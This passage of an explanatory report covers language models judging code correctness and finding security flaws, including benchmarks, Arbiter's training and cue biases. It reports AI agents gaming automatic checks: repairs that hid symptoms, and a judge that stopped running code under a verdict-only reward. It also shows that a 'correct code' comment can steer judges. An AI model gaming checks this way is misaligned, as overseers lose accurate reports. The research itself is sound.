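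One small part of the final resembled what a model judge does. The organisers sent out 13 warnings in the format that code-checking tools use, 8 of them valid and 5 not, and asked whether each described a real flaw. Two teams that relied mainly on a language model's opinion got 10 and 9 right. Calling every warning valid would have got 8 right.

Repairs were hard to check automatically. Zhang and colleagues had two AI agents repair the planted flaws and kept the repairs that passed every automatic check, including the program's own tests. Experts who read them rejected 20 of 53 from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other. Some repairs hid the symptom, for example by limiting how many times an endless loop could run, and others changed what the program did in ways the tests didn't cover.

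The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 at the time, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the finalists found 83 more in widely used software during a follow-up programme that ended in March 2026.

### What Claude Mythos Preview found in real software

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, used a newer model to search real software on a much larger scale. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe the method:

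1. The model rates every file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting bug.
2. Separate copies of the model start on the highest-rated files, each with an instruction that amounts to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program."
3. Each copy reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be and runs the program to check. It then reports either no bug or a bug with an input that triggers it.
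4. Another copy reviews the reports and removes the trivial ones.

One of the flaws was in FFmpeg, a program that many video services use. FFmpeg divides each frame of a video into numbered slices and records which slice every block of the picture belongs to. The highest number it can record, 65,535, also means "no slice yet". Real videos have only a few slices per frame, so the two meanings never clash. But an attacker can build a frame with 65,536 slices, one of them numbered 65,535. The program then treats a block that doesn't exist as part of that slice and writes outside its own memory. The flaw had been there since 2010, although FFmpeg is one of the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world.

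By May 2026, Anthropic had 23,019 candidate flaws in open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and 1,094 (62.4%) to be both real and high or critical. The model therefore overrated the severity of about three in ten of the real flaws. Carlini and colleagues had reported better agreement in April, when reviewers gave the same severity as the model in 89% of 198 reports.

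Few of these findings have been independently tested by a project's maintainers, who decide whether to accept the report and fix the code. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes the company's count of 1,596 flaws disclosed and 97 patched as of 22 May. Five months into the project, only 9.8% of the findings had reached a maintainer and 202 had a fix, according to the security company VulnCheck. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objects that Anthropic withholds the details, and disputes that the model is better than others at finding flaws. With so few patches, outsiders can verify only a small part of the total. The low number doesn't show that the reports are wrong, since Anthropic says that human checking is what slows disclosure.

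### Finding some flaws and ruling on every function

A model can be good at finding flaws in a large codebase and still be a poor judge of single functions. Suppose 100 of a project's 10,000 functions each contain one flaw. An agent that finds ten of the flaws and proves each one with a crash has given the maintainers ten things to fix and no false alarms. But it has caught only 10% of the flaws, and anyone who assumed the unflagged functions were safe would accept 90 vulnerable ones.

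If a judge had to accept or reject each of 10,000 functions, 100 of them vulnerable, a catch rate of 90% and a false-rejection rate of 5% would lead it to flag 90 vulnerable functions and 495 sound ones. Only about 15% of its alarms would be right. Claude Opus 4.8's false-rejection rate on the vulnerability pairs was 55%. The rate would probably be lower on ordinary functions, many of which never handle outside input, but it would have to be far lower for the alarms to be useful.

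The agent can also keep trying. Carlini and colleagues ran their agent about a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD, for less than $20,000. It found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash the machine remotely, along with several dozen other problems. If a single run has a 0.5% chance of finding a particular flaw, a thousand runs have a 99% chance of finding it at least once. Repetition helps because each report comes with an input that somebody can run to check it. A judge that read the code a thousand times without running it, and rejected it after a single alarm, would reject almost everything.

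Anthropic's figures don't provide a catch rate or a J, because the 90.6% is the share of checked alarms that were right, and nobody knows how many flaws the model missed. In another test, Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, and it caused a crash at fewer than one in ten. The rest may or may not be safe. Cichoń and Dmitruk didn't test Mythos Preview on their pairs, so it's unclear how much better it would do there than Claude Opus 4.8.

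Proving a flaw by crashing the program works best for memory errors. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on these partly because the tool AddressSanitizer detects them reliably while a program runs. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, used it to find 112 flaws in Firefox, all of them real. The same tool wouldn't detect the SQL injection in `find_scores`, because the function returns everyone's scores without crashing. To confirm that flaw, an agent would have to know that students aren't allowed to see each other's scores.

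## Reading the code compared with running tests

One counterexample is enough to prove a program faulty. Passing tests don't prove it correct, but they are evidence that it works on the kinds of input tested. If a program fails on a share *q* of the inputs that a random generator produces, the chance that *n* random tests all pass is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With 100,000 tests, that chance is below 5% when *q* exceeds about 3 in 100,000, so a tester who sees no failures can be fairly confident that *q* is smaller than that. But if the generator never produces an empty list, the tests provide no evidence about how the program handles one.

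A reader can notice that code has no check for an empty list, or that a loop will take too long on a large input, without needing such an input. Readers are more likely to miss faults that depend on how values change over many steps, which a computer carries out without error. Both reading and testing tend to miss a fault that no single line reveals and only a very rare input triggers.

### Breaking programs that had passed their tests

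The Universal Online Judge (UOJ) is a Chinese contest site where users can attack each other's accepted programs by submitting inputs that might make them fail. The site checks that the input is legal, runs a reference solution to get the right answer, and compares that answer with the program's output. If the attack works, the site adds the input to its tests and reruns every full-score program for that problem.

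In *Beyond Problem Solving*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used these attacks to build a benchmark called UOJ-Bench. It has an easier set of 479 faulty programs that the standard tests expose, and a harder set of 1,046 that passed those tests before a user's attack exposed their faults. An earlier benchmark, in *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025), set a similar task with 324 wrong programs, but Xu and colleagues report that only 42 of them had faults that the standard tests missed.

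The prompt says that the program has a bug and asks for a short script that prints one failing input. The task therefore measures how well a model can demonstrate a bug, not whether it can tell faulty programs from correct ones. Gemini 3 Pro Preview (2025) did best of the eight models in the main results, finding a failing input in one attempt for 61.4% of the programs in the easier set and 44.2% in the harder one.

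*Beyond Problem Solving* (ICML 2026) states in its abstract that even the strongest models miss over half of a set of faulty submissions in one attempt. That was already out of date, because results in the paper's appendix imply that GPT-5.2 (2025) at high reasoning effort broke about 59% of the harder set.

Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) broke only 9.0%. It wrote about 1,600 tokens (pieces of words) per answer, compared with 20,900 for Gemini, so it probably had little room to reason.

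Slow programs were the hardest to break. GPT-5.2 broke 66% of the programs that gave wrong answers and 64% of those that crashed, but only 42% of those that exceeded the time limit. To expose a slow program, a model has to construct a large input with the structure that makes it slow.

Models sometimes broke programs for problems they couldn't solve. In the harder set, Gemini broke 60% of the programs for problems it had solved and 30% of those for problems it had not.

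Gemini also repaired 42 of the 216 programs in the harder repair set without being able to find an input that made them fail. Xu and colleagues suspect that it recognised familiar mistakes. For example, a model may change `(a-b)%m` to `(a-b+m)%m` because programmers often make that correction. To prove the bug, it would have to find an input that makes `a` smaller than `b` when the program reaches that line, since C++ then gives a negative remainder.

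### What repeated attempts cost

Xu and colleagues gave Gemini up to 100 attempts at each of 100 programs from the harder set, and it broke 93 of them. One of the seven it never broke merges many connections in a network into one and later divides by a combined value. The program does all its arithmetic with remainders after division by 998,244,353, and it fails if the combined value leaves a remainder of zero. If such values behaved like random numbers, that would happen about once in a billion cases. Someone reading the code could notice that it doesn't check for zero, but would still have to design a network that produces a remainder of zero.

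At the prices Xu and colleagues list, one attempt by Gemini costs about $0.26, so 100 attempts cost $26. GPT-OSS-120B (2025) was weaker in a single attempt but so cheap that it broke more programs for the same money. They estimate that around 20,000 attempts with it cost about $1 per program. UOJ receives roughly 100,000 submissions a year, so checking them all this way would cost on the order of $100,000, compared with less than $500 for running the tests.

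This estimate may be too low for ordinary submissions. The listed token counts and prices give about $0.0006 per attempt, or $12.60 for 20,000 attempts. An average of $1 is plausible if most programs break early and the attempts then stop. But a correct program never breaks, so it would always use all 20,000 attempts.

### Errors nobody had found

Xu and colleagues also tried to break 5,060 programs that had full scores and no known fault. They chose more programs from problems with many past attacks because undiscovered errors seemed more likely there. With many attempts, GPT-OSS-120B broke over 10% of the programs. The rate varied widely between problems, exceeding 5% on about 30 and 10% on about 20.

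A random sample of full-score programs gives a better idea of how common such errors are. GPT-OSS-120B found inputs that broke 200 of the 4,854 programs (4.1%) within ten attempts each. The true share of faulty programs must be higher, since the model won't have found every fault. UOJ's own reference solutions still passed on the new inputs, so the failures weren't simply due to bad tests.

If 4% of the programs labelled correct are faulty, a perfect judge would appear to have a false-rejection rate of 4%. The distortion could be larger with other test suites, because UOJ's tests are unusually thorough after users have added to them for years.

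### Rejecting a program without proving the fault

Deng and colleagues used the same 1,046 programs but didn't tell the judges that the programs were faulty. Each judge had to decide whether to accept each program. If a judge rejected one, it also had to supply a script that printed an input that made the program fail.

| Judge | Rejected | Broke with a legal input |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 89.9% | 77.0% |
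| Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) | 75.7% | 67.1% |
| GLM-5.2 (2026) | 76.8% | 57.3% |
| Arbiter (2026), runs code | 83.4% | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 75.5% | 38.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (2025) | 77.1% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (2026) | 87.6% | 10.9% |

The rejection rates are a poor measure of how well the judges could prove a fault. GPT-OSS-120B rejected slightly more programs than Claude Opus 4.8 but found working counterexamples for less than a third as many. Claude could support 89% of its rejections with a counterexample, but Qwen could support only 12%.

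GPT-OSS-120B scored 20.1%, almost the same as the 20.2% it scored when Xu and colleagues told it that every program had a bug. So its main difficulty was probably constructing an input that makes the program fail, rather than suspecting a bug.

A judge can have a sound reason to reject a program without finding an input that makes it fail. The share of programs for which it found such an input is therefore a lower limit on how often it had a good reason to reject, and the share it rejected is an upper limit.

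### Whether running code helps

UOJ-Bench has no correct programs, so only USACO-Judge can provide a false-rejection rate. The next table covers the harder part of USACO-Judge, which has 210 correct programs and 420 faulty ones. The catch rates and J are approximate because they are calculated from reported accuracy and recall. A missing verdict counts as an error.

| Judge | Catch rate | Correct programs accepted | J (points) | Faulty programs broken |
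|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, reads only | 96% | 80% | 76 | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reads only | 86% | 76% | 62 | 71% |
| Arbiter, runs code | 93% | 67% | 60 | 79% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, runs code | 73% | 86% | 60 | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reads only | 90% | 68% | 57 | 88% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, runs code | 67% | 61% | 29 | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reads only | 78% | 51% | 28 | 42% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, reads only | 75% | 50% | 25 | 37% |
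| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reads only | 84% | 25% | 9 | 22% |

When they only read the code, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and GPT-OSS-120B were about as accurate as a judge that rejects every program. Only Qwen came close to rejecting everything, since it rejected three quarters of the correct programs and GPT-OSS-120B rejected half.

Deng and colleagues tested two models with and without the ability to run code, and both did better with it. Qwen's accuracy barely changed, from 64.6% to 65.3%, but its J rose by 20 points because it accepted far more correct programs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's J rose by about 31 points. Both models caught fewer faulty programs when they could run code, so most of the benefit was in recognising correct code.

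A stronger model can make up for not running code. GPT-5.5 only read the programs, but it had a higher J and broke more of the faulty ones than any judge that could run them. Deng and colleagues didn't let GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 run code, so it's unclear how much doing so would help the strongest models.

The kind of access also matters. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-120B ten successive attempts, showing it the faulty program's output after each failure, and it did no better than with ten independent attempts. In Deng and colleagues' set-up, a judge can write a slow but simple solution and compare it with the program on thousands of inputs before answering. That is a more powerful check than seeing one output at a time, though the different models could also explain the difference in results.

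### How Arbiter learned to look for proof

Deng and colleagues trained the judge Arbiter from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 20,000 programs, 85% of them faulty. In the trial run that rewarded only correct verdicts, the share of attempts in which the judge ran nothing rose from 45% to over 70%.

For Arbiter they therefore made most of the reward for a correct rejection depend on a counterexample:

| What the judge achieved on a faulty program | Reward |
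|---|---|
| Rejected it | 0.05 |
| Wrote a script that runs | 0.05 |
| Produced a legal input | 0.10 |
| Broke the program with that input | 0.75 |
| Named the right type of failure | 0.05 |

A judge earns the full 1.00 for correctly accepting a program, without giving any proof, because no test could prove the program correct. It earns a bonus of 0.10 if it breaks a program that passed the official tests.

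A rough calculation shows why this discourages guessing. Under the verdict-only reward, always rejecting earns an average of 0.85 and always accepting earns 0.15. Under the new scheme, a judge that always rejects and submits a legal input that doesn't expose the bug earns 0.20 on each faulty program. If it earns nothing on correct programs, its average is 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.17, about what always accepting earns. To do much better, a judge has to work out which programs are faulty and find inputs that make them fail.

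Before training, Qwen broke 40.6% of the faulty programs in the two benchmarks combined when it could run code. Arbiter broke 62.7%. It tried to break more of them, and more of its attempts worked.

The better of the two step-80 versions of Arbiter described in the opening section had a J of 66 points on the harder problems. The finished Arbiter caught more faulty programs but also rejected more correct ones, which lowered its J to about 60. Searching harder for counterexamples therefore didn't make its verdicts on correct programs more reliable.

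### Two faults that the official tests missed

Arbiter broke some programs that had full official scores. One was written for a contest problem about up to 200,000 cows playing a game similar to rock-paper-scissors. Arbiter first compared the program with a simple solution on random inputs, 2,000 at a time, and found no wrong answers. It then found a leftover loop in the code that ran *c*² times for every group of *c* cows with the same strategy. Arbiter put all 200,000 cows into one group, which made the loop run 40 billion times, and the program exceeded its time limit.

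The second program had to build a list of numbers that met certain minimum and maximum requirements. It used 0 to mean that a position had no minimum, but 0 was also a legal minimum. When the input required a single number with a minimum of 0, the program reported that no such list existed, although [0] works. This resembles the FFmpeg flaw in the previous section, where one number also had two meanings.

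In the first case, random tests would almost certainly have missed the fault, because randomly generated cows rarely share a strategy in such large numbers. Reading the code revealed the suspicious loop, and running the program proved it was too slow. In the second, Arbiter spotted the double meaning while tracing the code and confirmed it with a tiny input.

Arbiter used the same combination of reading and testing to correctly accept a program that tracked the best square in a grid as the grid's values increased. It compared the program with a simple solution on 100,000 random inputs and found no difference. It also worked out from the code that the largest legal input needs at most 18.75 million steps, then timed a large input at 0.088 seconds. The calculation ruled out a slow case, which the random tests could not have done.

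### Wrong programs that passed small test suites

Contest sites have thorough tests. The best-known benchmarks for code-writing models had far fewer, and in 2023 Liu, Xia and colleagues, in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, showed how much this mattered. HumanEval had an average of 9.6 tests per problem. One problem asks for the common elements of two lists, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's answer worked essentially like this:

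```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = list(set(l1) & set(l2))
    shared.sort()
    return list(set(shared))
```

The third line sorts the list, but the last line turns it back into a set, which has no guaranteed order. Small sets of small numbers often come out sorted in Python, so the program passed HumanEval's tests. It fails when both lists are `[6, 8, 1]`. A reader who knows that sets have no order could spot the mistake without running the code.

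Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus to create more tests automatically:

1. They showed ChatGPT the reference solution and some existing tests, and asked it for difficult inputs.
2. A program made many small changes to these inputs, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list.
3. Hand-written rules removed illegal inputs.
4. The remaining inputs went to both the reference solution and the program under test, and any difference counted as a failure.

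Adding tests to HumanEval raised the average to 764.1 per problem. Across 26 models from 2023 and earlier, the largest drop in measured pass rates was between 19.3% and 28.9%, depending on how many attempts a model had. Two open models that had not outscored ChatGPT on the original tests did so on the expanded set. Liu and colleagues also found errors in some of HumanEval's reference solutions.

The choice of tests mattered more than their number. A reduced version with an average of 16.1 tests per problem was almost as effective as the full one, because Liu and colleagues kept the tests that caught faults the others missed.

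Model-written tests also have gaps, as the SWE-Mutation results showed. EvalPlus had a reference solution that supplied the right answer for every new input. A new program usually has no reference solution, so a judge that writes its own tests also has to work out the expected results.

### Tests that reject correct solutions

A failed test can be misleading as well. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from real Python projects. In each task, a model receives a problem report and changes the project's code, and it passes if the hidden tests succeed. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026 and explained the decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*.

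OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that its model o3 (2025) didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For instance, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions. A correct solution that used another name failed.
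- In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't ask for. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that fixed three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed, so the share of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark is probably lower. The flawed tasks OpenAI found make up about 16% of all 500, which is a minimum because it didn't audit the rest.

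Passing a flawed test can also be a bad sign, because the model may have relied on prior knowledge of the software. The tests for one task required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter. A model without this knowledge would have had to guess the requirement.

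OpenAI recommended the benchmark SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. In July 2026 it withdrew that recommendation too, estimating after an audit that about 30% of the tasks were broken (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*). The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* attributes the flaws to the tasks' origin in real software projects, which made some of them too strict, too vague or misleading.

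Labels from flawed tests distort a judge's measured catch rate in the same way equivalent mutants do. To correct this, someone has to read the description and decide whether the test's expected result follows from it, as OpenAI's engineers did.

### Using a judge and tests together

A judge can be combined with tests by having it screen programs before the official tests run. Deng and colleagues had Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking (2025) write 64 programs for each problem in LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems. A program chosen at random was correct 66.2% of the time. Choosing only from programs that the judge Arbiter accepted after one review raised this to 82.6%. Choosing from those with the most acceptances over eight reviews raised it to 84.6%. A perfect judge would have reached 86.3%, because for some problems none of the 64 programs was correct.

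The best earlier method in the comparison reached 73.7%, and CodeT, which ranks programs using tests written by a model, reached 70.5%. Those results come from other sets of programs written by the same model, and the methods used different amounts of computation, so the size of Arbiter's lead is uncertain.

Arbiter's J was about 85 points on the Qwen3-30B programs, much higher than on the harder part of USACO-Judge. Deng and colleagues deliberately filled that set with faulty programs of every quality, including many that passed most of the tests. A judge will probably do better on a model's ordinary output than on a set chosen this way.

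A judge can also explain what to fix. Deng and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B revise faulty programs up to eight times, with feedback from either the official judge (a verdict and a partial score) or Arbiter (a verdict and a diagnosis). On the 12 hardest problems, the average best score out of 100 was 35.5 with official feedback and 39.1 with Arbiter's. Arbiter's diagnosis was usually more useful for repairs than the script that produced its counterexample, because a counterexample shows that the program is wrong, while the diagnosis often identifies the responsible line.

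The researchers tried this on the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allows 50 submissions per problem. GPT-OSS-120B's expected score was 335 points with official feedback and 385 with Arbiter's, and a gold medal required 361. Arbiter's reviews didn't count as submissions, and the two approaches used different amounts of computation. The result shows that a judge can save submissions, but not that it is more efficient overall.

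A second model can also suggest what a judge should check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a judge from the Qwen3.5 family assessing a program that builds a tree with *n* points and a given total of subtree sizes. The judge traced the sample inputs and one trivial case by hand, then accepted the program, which failed six of its ten hidden tests. A critic model pointed out that the program refused only totals below *n*, although the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. With three points, a total of 4 is impossible, but the program would not refuse it. The judge confirmed the claim, traced a new input of its own and rejected the program. This is a single example chosen to illustrate the method, but it shows how a specific claim can lead a judge to examine inputs beyond the samples, even when it can't run the code.

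The most lasting way to combine code reading with testing is to turn the failing inputs a model finds into tests. Anyone can then run them on every later program for the same problem with almost no extra effort. UOJ already does this with successful attacks. *CodeHacker* (2026) describes an agent that searches for failing inputs for programs that pass a benchmark's tests but fail the official ones. *Codehacks* (Hort and Moonen, 2025) collects 288,617 failing inputs that people produced for 5,578 problems on the contest site Codeforces.

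### Cost per program

Deng and colleagues estimated what each judge's output cost per program. The last column combines UOJ-Bench and USACO-Judge.

| Judge | Output cost per program | Faulty programs broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, reads only | $1.13 | 75.7% |
| GPT-5.5, reads only | $0.29 | 81.5% |
| GLM-5.2, reads only | $0.26 | 66.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, runs code | $0.030 | 57.8% |
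| Arbiter, runs code | $0.0045 | 62.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reads only | $0.0011 | 16.1% |

Arbiter's cost is close to what UOJ pays to run its tests, which is at most half a cent per submission. The estimate leaves out the cost of reading the input and running code, so the real difference is larger. It also leaves out training.

A cheap judge could check every program first, so that an expensive one checks only the programs the first hasn't broken. The saving depends on how common faults are. Suppose Arbiter checks 1,000 programs for about $4.50, and GPT-5.5 then checks the ones Arbiter hasn't broken. If half the programs are faulty and Arbiter breaks 63% of those, GPT-5.5 has 685 left to check, and the total cost is about $203, compared with $290 for GPT-5.5 to check all 1,000. If only one program in ten is faulty, 937 are left and the total is about $276. Skipping the programs that Arbiter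 accepts would save much more, but any faults Arbiter missed would get no second check.

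## Why plausible-looking faulty code is accepted

Judges that only read code still accept some faulty programs. In Deng and colleagues' tests, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted about a quarter of the programs that UOJ users had broken. There are at least three possible reasons, and the `>` mutant of the exam-score function can illustrate each of them:

- The judge relies on names and comments. The function's description says "at least mark" and one variable has the name `passed`, so the judge assumes that the code counts everyone who passed.
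- The judge doesn't work through the input that triggers the fault. It tries scores of 40 and 60 with a pass mark of 50, sees no error, and never tries a score of exactly 50.
- The judge recognises a familiar solution. Loops like this one usually contain `>=`, and the judge overlooks that this one doesn't.

Each explanation predicts that a different change would help the judge.

| Cause of the mistake | Change that should raise the catch rate |
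|---|---|
| Misleading names and comments | Delete the comments and use neutral names |
| An input the judge didn't consider | Tell the judge which input to check |
| A familiar solution | Rewrite the program so that it looks unfamiliar |

### Comments that call the code correct

*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a judge's verdict depends on features of the code that don't affect what it does. The study used 2,000 programs that people had submitted to beginners' contests on AtCoder. For each of five programming languages, it included 200 problems, with one correct and one faulty program per problem. The faulty programs ran normally but gave wrong answers.

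The researchers deleted all existing comments, then made six kinds of harmless change. They asked six models from 2024 and early 2025 to reason about each program and call it correct or incorrect. On the unchanged programs in C++, Python, Java and JavaScript, GPT-4o (2024) accepted 84% to 90% of the correct ones and caught 57% to 63% of the faulty ones. Its results in Go, the fifth language, were similar. The table averages its results over all five languages.

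| Change to the program | Catch rate | False-rejection rate | J (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.5% | 13.5% | 46 |
| Comment "correct code" | 48.5% | 7.2% | 41 |
| Comment that an expert wrote it | 57.4% | 12.2% | 45 |
| Comment that a beginner wrote it | 65.9% | 18.7% | 47 |
| Comments describing the code wrongly | 76.7% | 38.0% | 39 |
| Variable names of 24 random letters | 55.0% | 13.8% | 41 |
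| One unused function added | 60.6% | 17.9% | 43 |

The comment "correct code" lowered GPT-4o's catch rate by 9 to 12 points in every language, but it also made the model accept more of the correct programs, so J fell by only about 5 points. Since the correct and faulty programs carried the same comment, a judge that relied on the comment alone would have had a J of zero. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024), the comment cut the catch rate from 79% to 63% but left J at about 45 points. For Llama-3.1-70B (2024), J rose from 32 to 36 points because, without the comment, the model had been rejecting almost half of the correct programs.

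The comment therefore mainly made the judges more willing to accept any program, with little effect on how well they could tell correct programs from faulty ones. It could still do harm, because anyone who wants to get faulty code past a judge can add those two words. The wrong descriptions instead made GPT-4o reject far more programs, both correct and faulty.

GPT-4o accepted 40% of the faulty programs even when they had no comments, so comments can't explain most of its false acceptances. Variable names don't seem to explain them either. If meaningful names had hidden the faults, random names should have raised the catch rate, but the rate fell by 4.5 points.

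### What the judge wrote before it accepted

One of the faulty programs in the study works out how many power strips somebody needs. Each strip has `a` sockets, the house has one socket, and the person needs `b`. A slightly simplified version looks like this:

```python
a, b = map(int, input().split())
extra = b - a
if extra < 0:
    print(0)
else:
    count = 1
    while extra > 0:
        extra -= a - 1
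        count += 1
    print(count)
```

If each strip has four sockets and the person needs three, the program prints 0, but the right answer is 1. The judge caught this fault in the original program.

When Moon and colleagues added the comment "correct code", the judge's response still identified the output as 0, "though logically it should be 1", but then classified the program as correct. A comment attributing the code to a recognised authority led to the same kind of mistake. With random variable names, the judge's reasoning was also wrong, and its response gave 0 as the correct output.

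So the comments changed the conclusion that the judge drew from sound reasoning, while the random names made the code harder to follow. Moon and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) accepted more Python programs as the random names got longer, and they suggest that the model may treat long names as a sign of sophistication. The example above is only one program, but it suggests that the model could instead be confusing the variables and accepting programs because it misses the fault.

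Large amounts of unused code had a similar effect. Adding one unused function had no consistent effect across models and languages, but adding eight lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's catch rate on Python programs from 63.5% to 46.7% and raised the share of correct programs it accepted from 79.7% to 89.3%. The eight functions made the faulty programs about five times as long, so the model may have been more likely to accept long programs or had more trouble finding the part that mattered.

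### Asking for test cases first

Moon and colleagues also tested whether test cases would make a judge rely less on such cues. Gemini 2.0 Flash first wrote at least three tests for each Python problem, using only the description. It then received the code and the tests and had to reason through them without running anything.

| Python programs, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Direct question | With test cases |
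|---|---|---|
| Catch rate, unchanged programs | 63.5% | 69.7% |
| False-rejection rate, unchanged programs | 20.3% | 36.2% |
| J, unchanged programs | 43 points | 34 points |
| Fall in catch rate from "correct code" | 11.7 points | 6.7 points |
| Fall in catch rate from random names | 11.7 points | 7.4 points |

Having the judge write tests and work through them by hand, without running them, reduced the effect of the comment and the random names but did not remove it. It also made the judge worse overall, because the judge rejected many more correct programs. The judge could have written a wrong expected result or made a mistake in working out the program's output, so the experiment doesn't show how much running real tests would help.

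### Notes about one of two programs

Moon and colleagues put their cues in the code, while *Bias in the Loop*, the 2026 rerun of CodeJudgeBench, put them in the prompt as short notes about the two programs the judge was comparing. Two of its three judges are very small, with about 3 and 4 billion parameters, and the third is a GPT model. The table shows how often the small judges chose the correct solution in the code-generation task when the note favoured or at least singled out the first program.

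| Judge and note about the first program | First program correct | Second program correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (2025), no note | 67.5% | 75.4% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, "confident" tone | 76.4% | 66.9% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, "refined" version | 76.7% | 65.5% | 71.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, long and detailed | 57.6% | 80.2% | 68.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B (2024), no note | 61.0% | 44.3% | 52.6% |
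| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, "confident" tone | 92.6% | 8.4% | 50.5% |

A note that the first program came with a confident tone moved Qwen3-4B's choices by about 9 points in each direction but left its average accuracy unchanged. The comment "correct code" produced the same pattern. The note had a very large effect on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, but that model was barely better than chance without any note, so it had almost no ability to judge the programs in the first place.

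The notes also mattered more when the programs were hard to judge. In the code-repair task, calling the wrong program a refined version lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 96% to 94% on easy pairs and from 55% to 37% on hard ones. This suggests that a cue influences the judge most when it can't tell from the code which program is correct.

It's less clear how far this applies to larger models. Describing the correct program as refined raised the GPT model's accuracy on code generation from 80.0% to 89.2%, but to save money, the researchers tested it only with the correct program first. Without the reverse test, the results don't show whether a misleading note would have lowered accuracy by as much. The paper is also inconsistent about the test-writing task. Its introduction attributes the fall to 62.5% to the note about "engaging trivia", but its results table gives 62.5% for a note naming a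 well-known model and 61.0% for the trivia note.

### Inputs that the judge didn't consider

The best evidence on unexamined inputs comes from Bayer and colleagues, who asked 14 models whether C programs violated a stated property. They deleted the comments from these programs too, so comments can't have caused the mistakes. The table shows how Claude Opus 4.7 sorted the 1,069 missed violations by cause.

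| Property | Missed violations | Edge case not considered | Noticed but excused | Wrong reasoning | Confused "can" with "must" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 273 | 68% | 28% | 3% | 0% |
| No data race | 205 | 52% | 35% | 13% | 0% |
| No overflow | 214 | 40% | 32% | 27% | 2% |
| Never calls the error function | 241 | 37% | 21% | 33% | 5% |
| Always terminates | 136 | 7% | 18% | 26% | 49% |
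| All | 1,069 | 44% | 27% | 19% | 8% |

In the largest category, the model followed the program's normal behaviour but did not consider the input or sequence of events that causes the violation. This was most common for memory errors and data races, which often need an unusual size or unlucky timing to occur. A data race occurs when two parts of a program use the same memory at the same time and at least one of them changes it.

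In a further 19%, the model did examine the code's behaviour but got it wrong. Ministral 3 8B (2025), for instance, had to say whether this code, called with `f(4)`, ever reaches the error function:

```c
void f(int n) {
    if (n < 3) return;
    n--;
    f(n);
    reach_error();
}
```

The function calls itself with 3 and then with 2, and the last call returns immediately. The program then continues on the line after `f(n)`, which calls the error function. The model wrote that this call never happens. The program takes no input, so the model only had to follow a single run to the end. For the loop that keeps subtracting 2 until it reaches 0, Mistral Large 3 (2025) noted that an odd number wraps around below zero, but wrongly concluded that the subtraction must still reach 0 eventually.

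The last column covers misreadings of the question. Some models found that the program could terminate and answered as if it always would.

These categories are limited as evidence. The language model that assigned them was also one of the 14 judges in the study, and people checked only some of the answers. The list had no category for a judge that relied on a variable name or recognised a known program, so such cases would have ended up under another heading. What a model writes before its verdict also may not be the cause of that verdict.

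The training experiment in the same study more directly supports the explanation that judges miss faults because they fail to follow the program's behaviour. Training Qwen3-8B (2025) on records of how bugs arise raised its catch rate, but training it on the same C programs without the records made it worse, so the gain didn't come from seeing more C code. When the trained model used extended reasoning, its catch rate among finished answers was about 26 points higher than the untrained model's without extended reasoning, and false rejections barely changed. That figure is probably too high, because the unfinished answers may have concerned harder programs.

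### Faults that the judge noticed and excused

In 27% of misses, the models noticed the bug but excused it, which none of the three explanations covers. In one program, a record takes up 40 bytes of memory, but the code sets 41 bytes to zero. Devstral 2 (2025) worked out both numbers, then called the extra byte acceptable because it was "still within the stack", the area of memory where the program keeps its local variables. The question was whether the program ever writes outside the record, which it does, but the model judged whether the program would probably crash.

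The power-strip program is another example, since the judge identified the wrong output but still accepted the program after reading a comment that praised it. Much of the harm from comments may therefore occur at the last step, when a judge decides whether an oddity it has found is a fault. That would be consistent with the small effect on J, because comments would also make the judge dismiss its doubts about correct programs.

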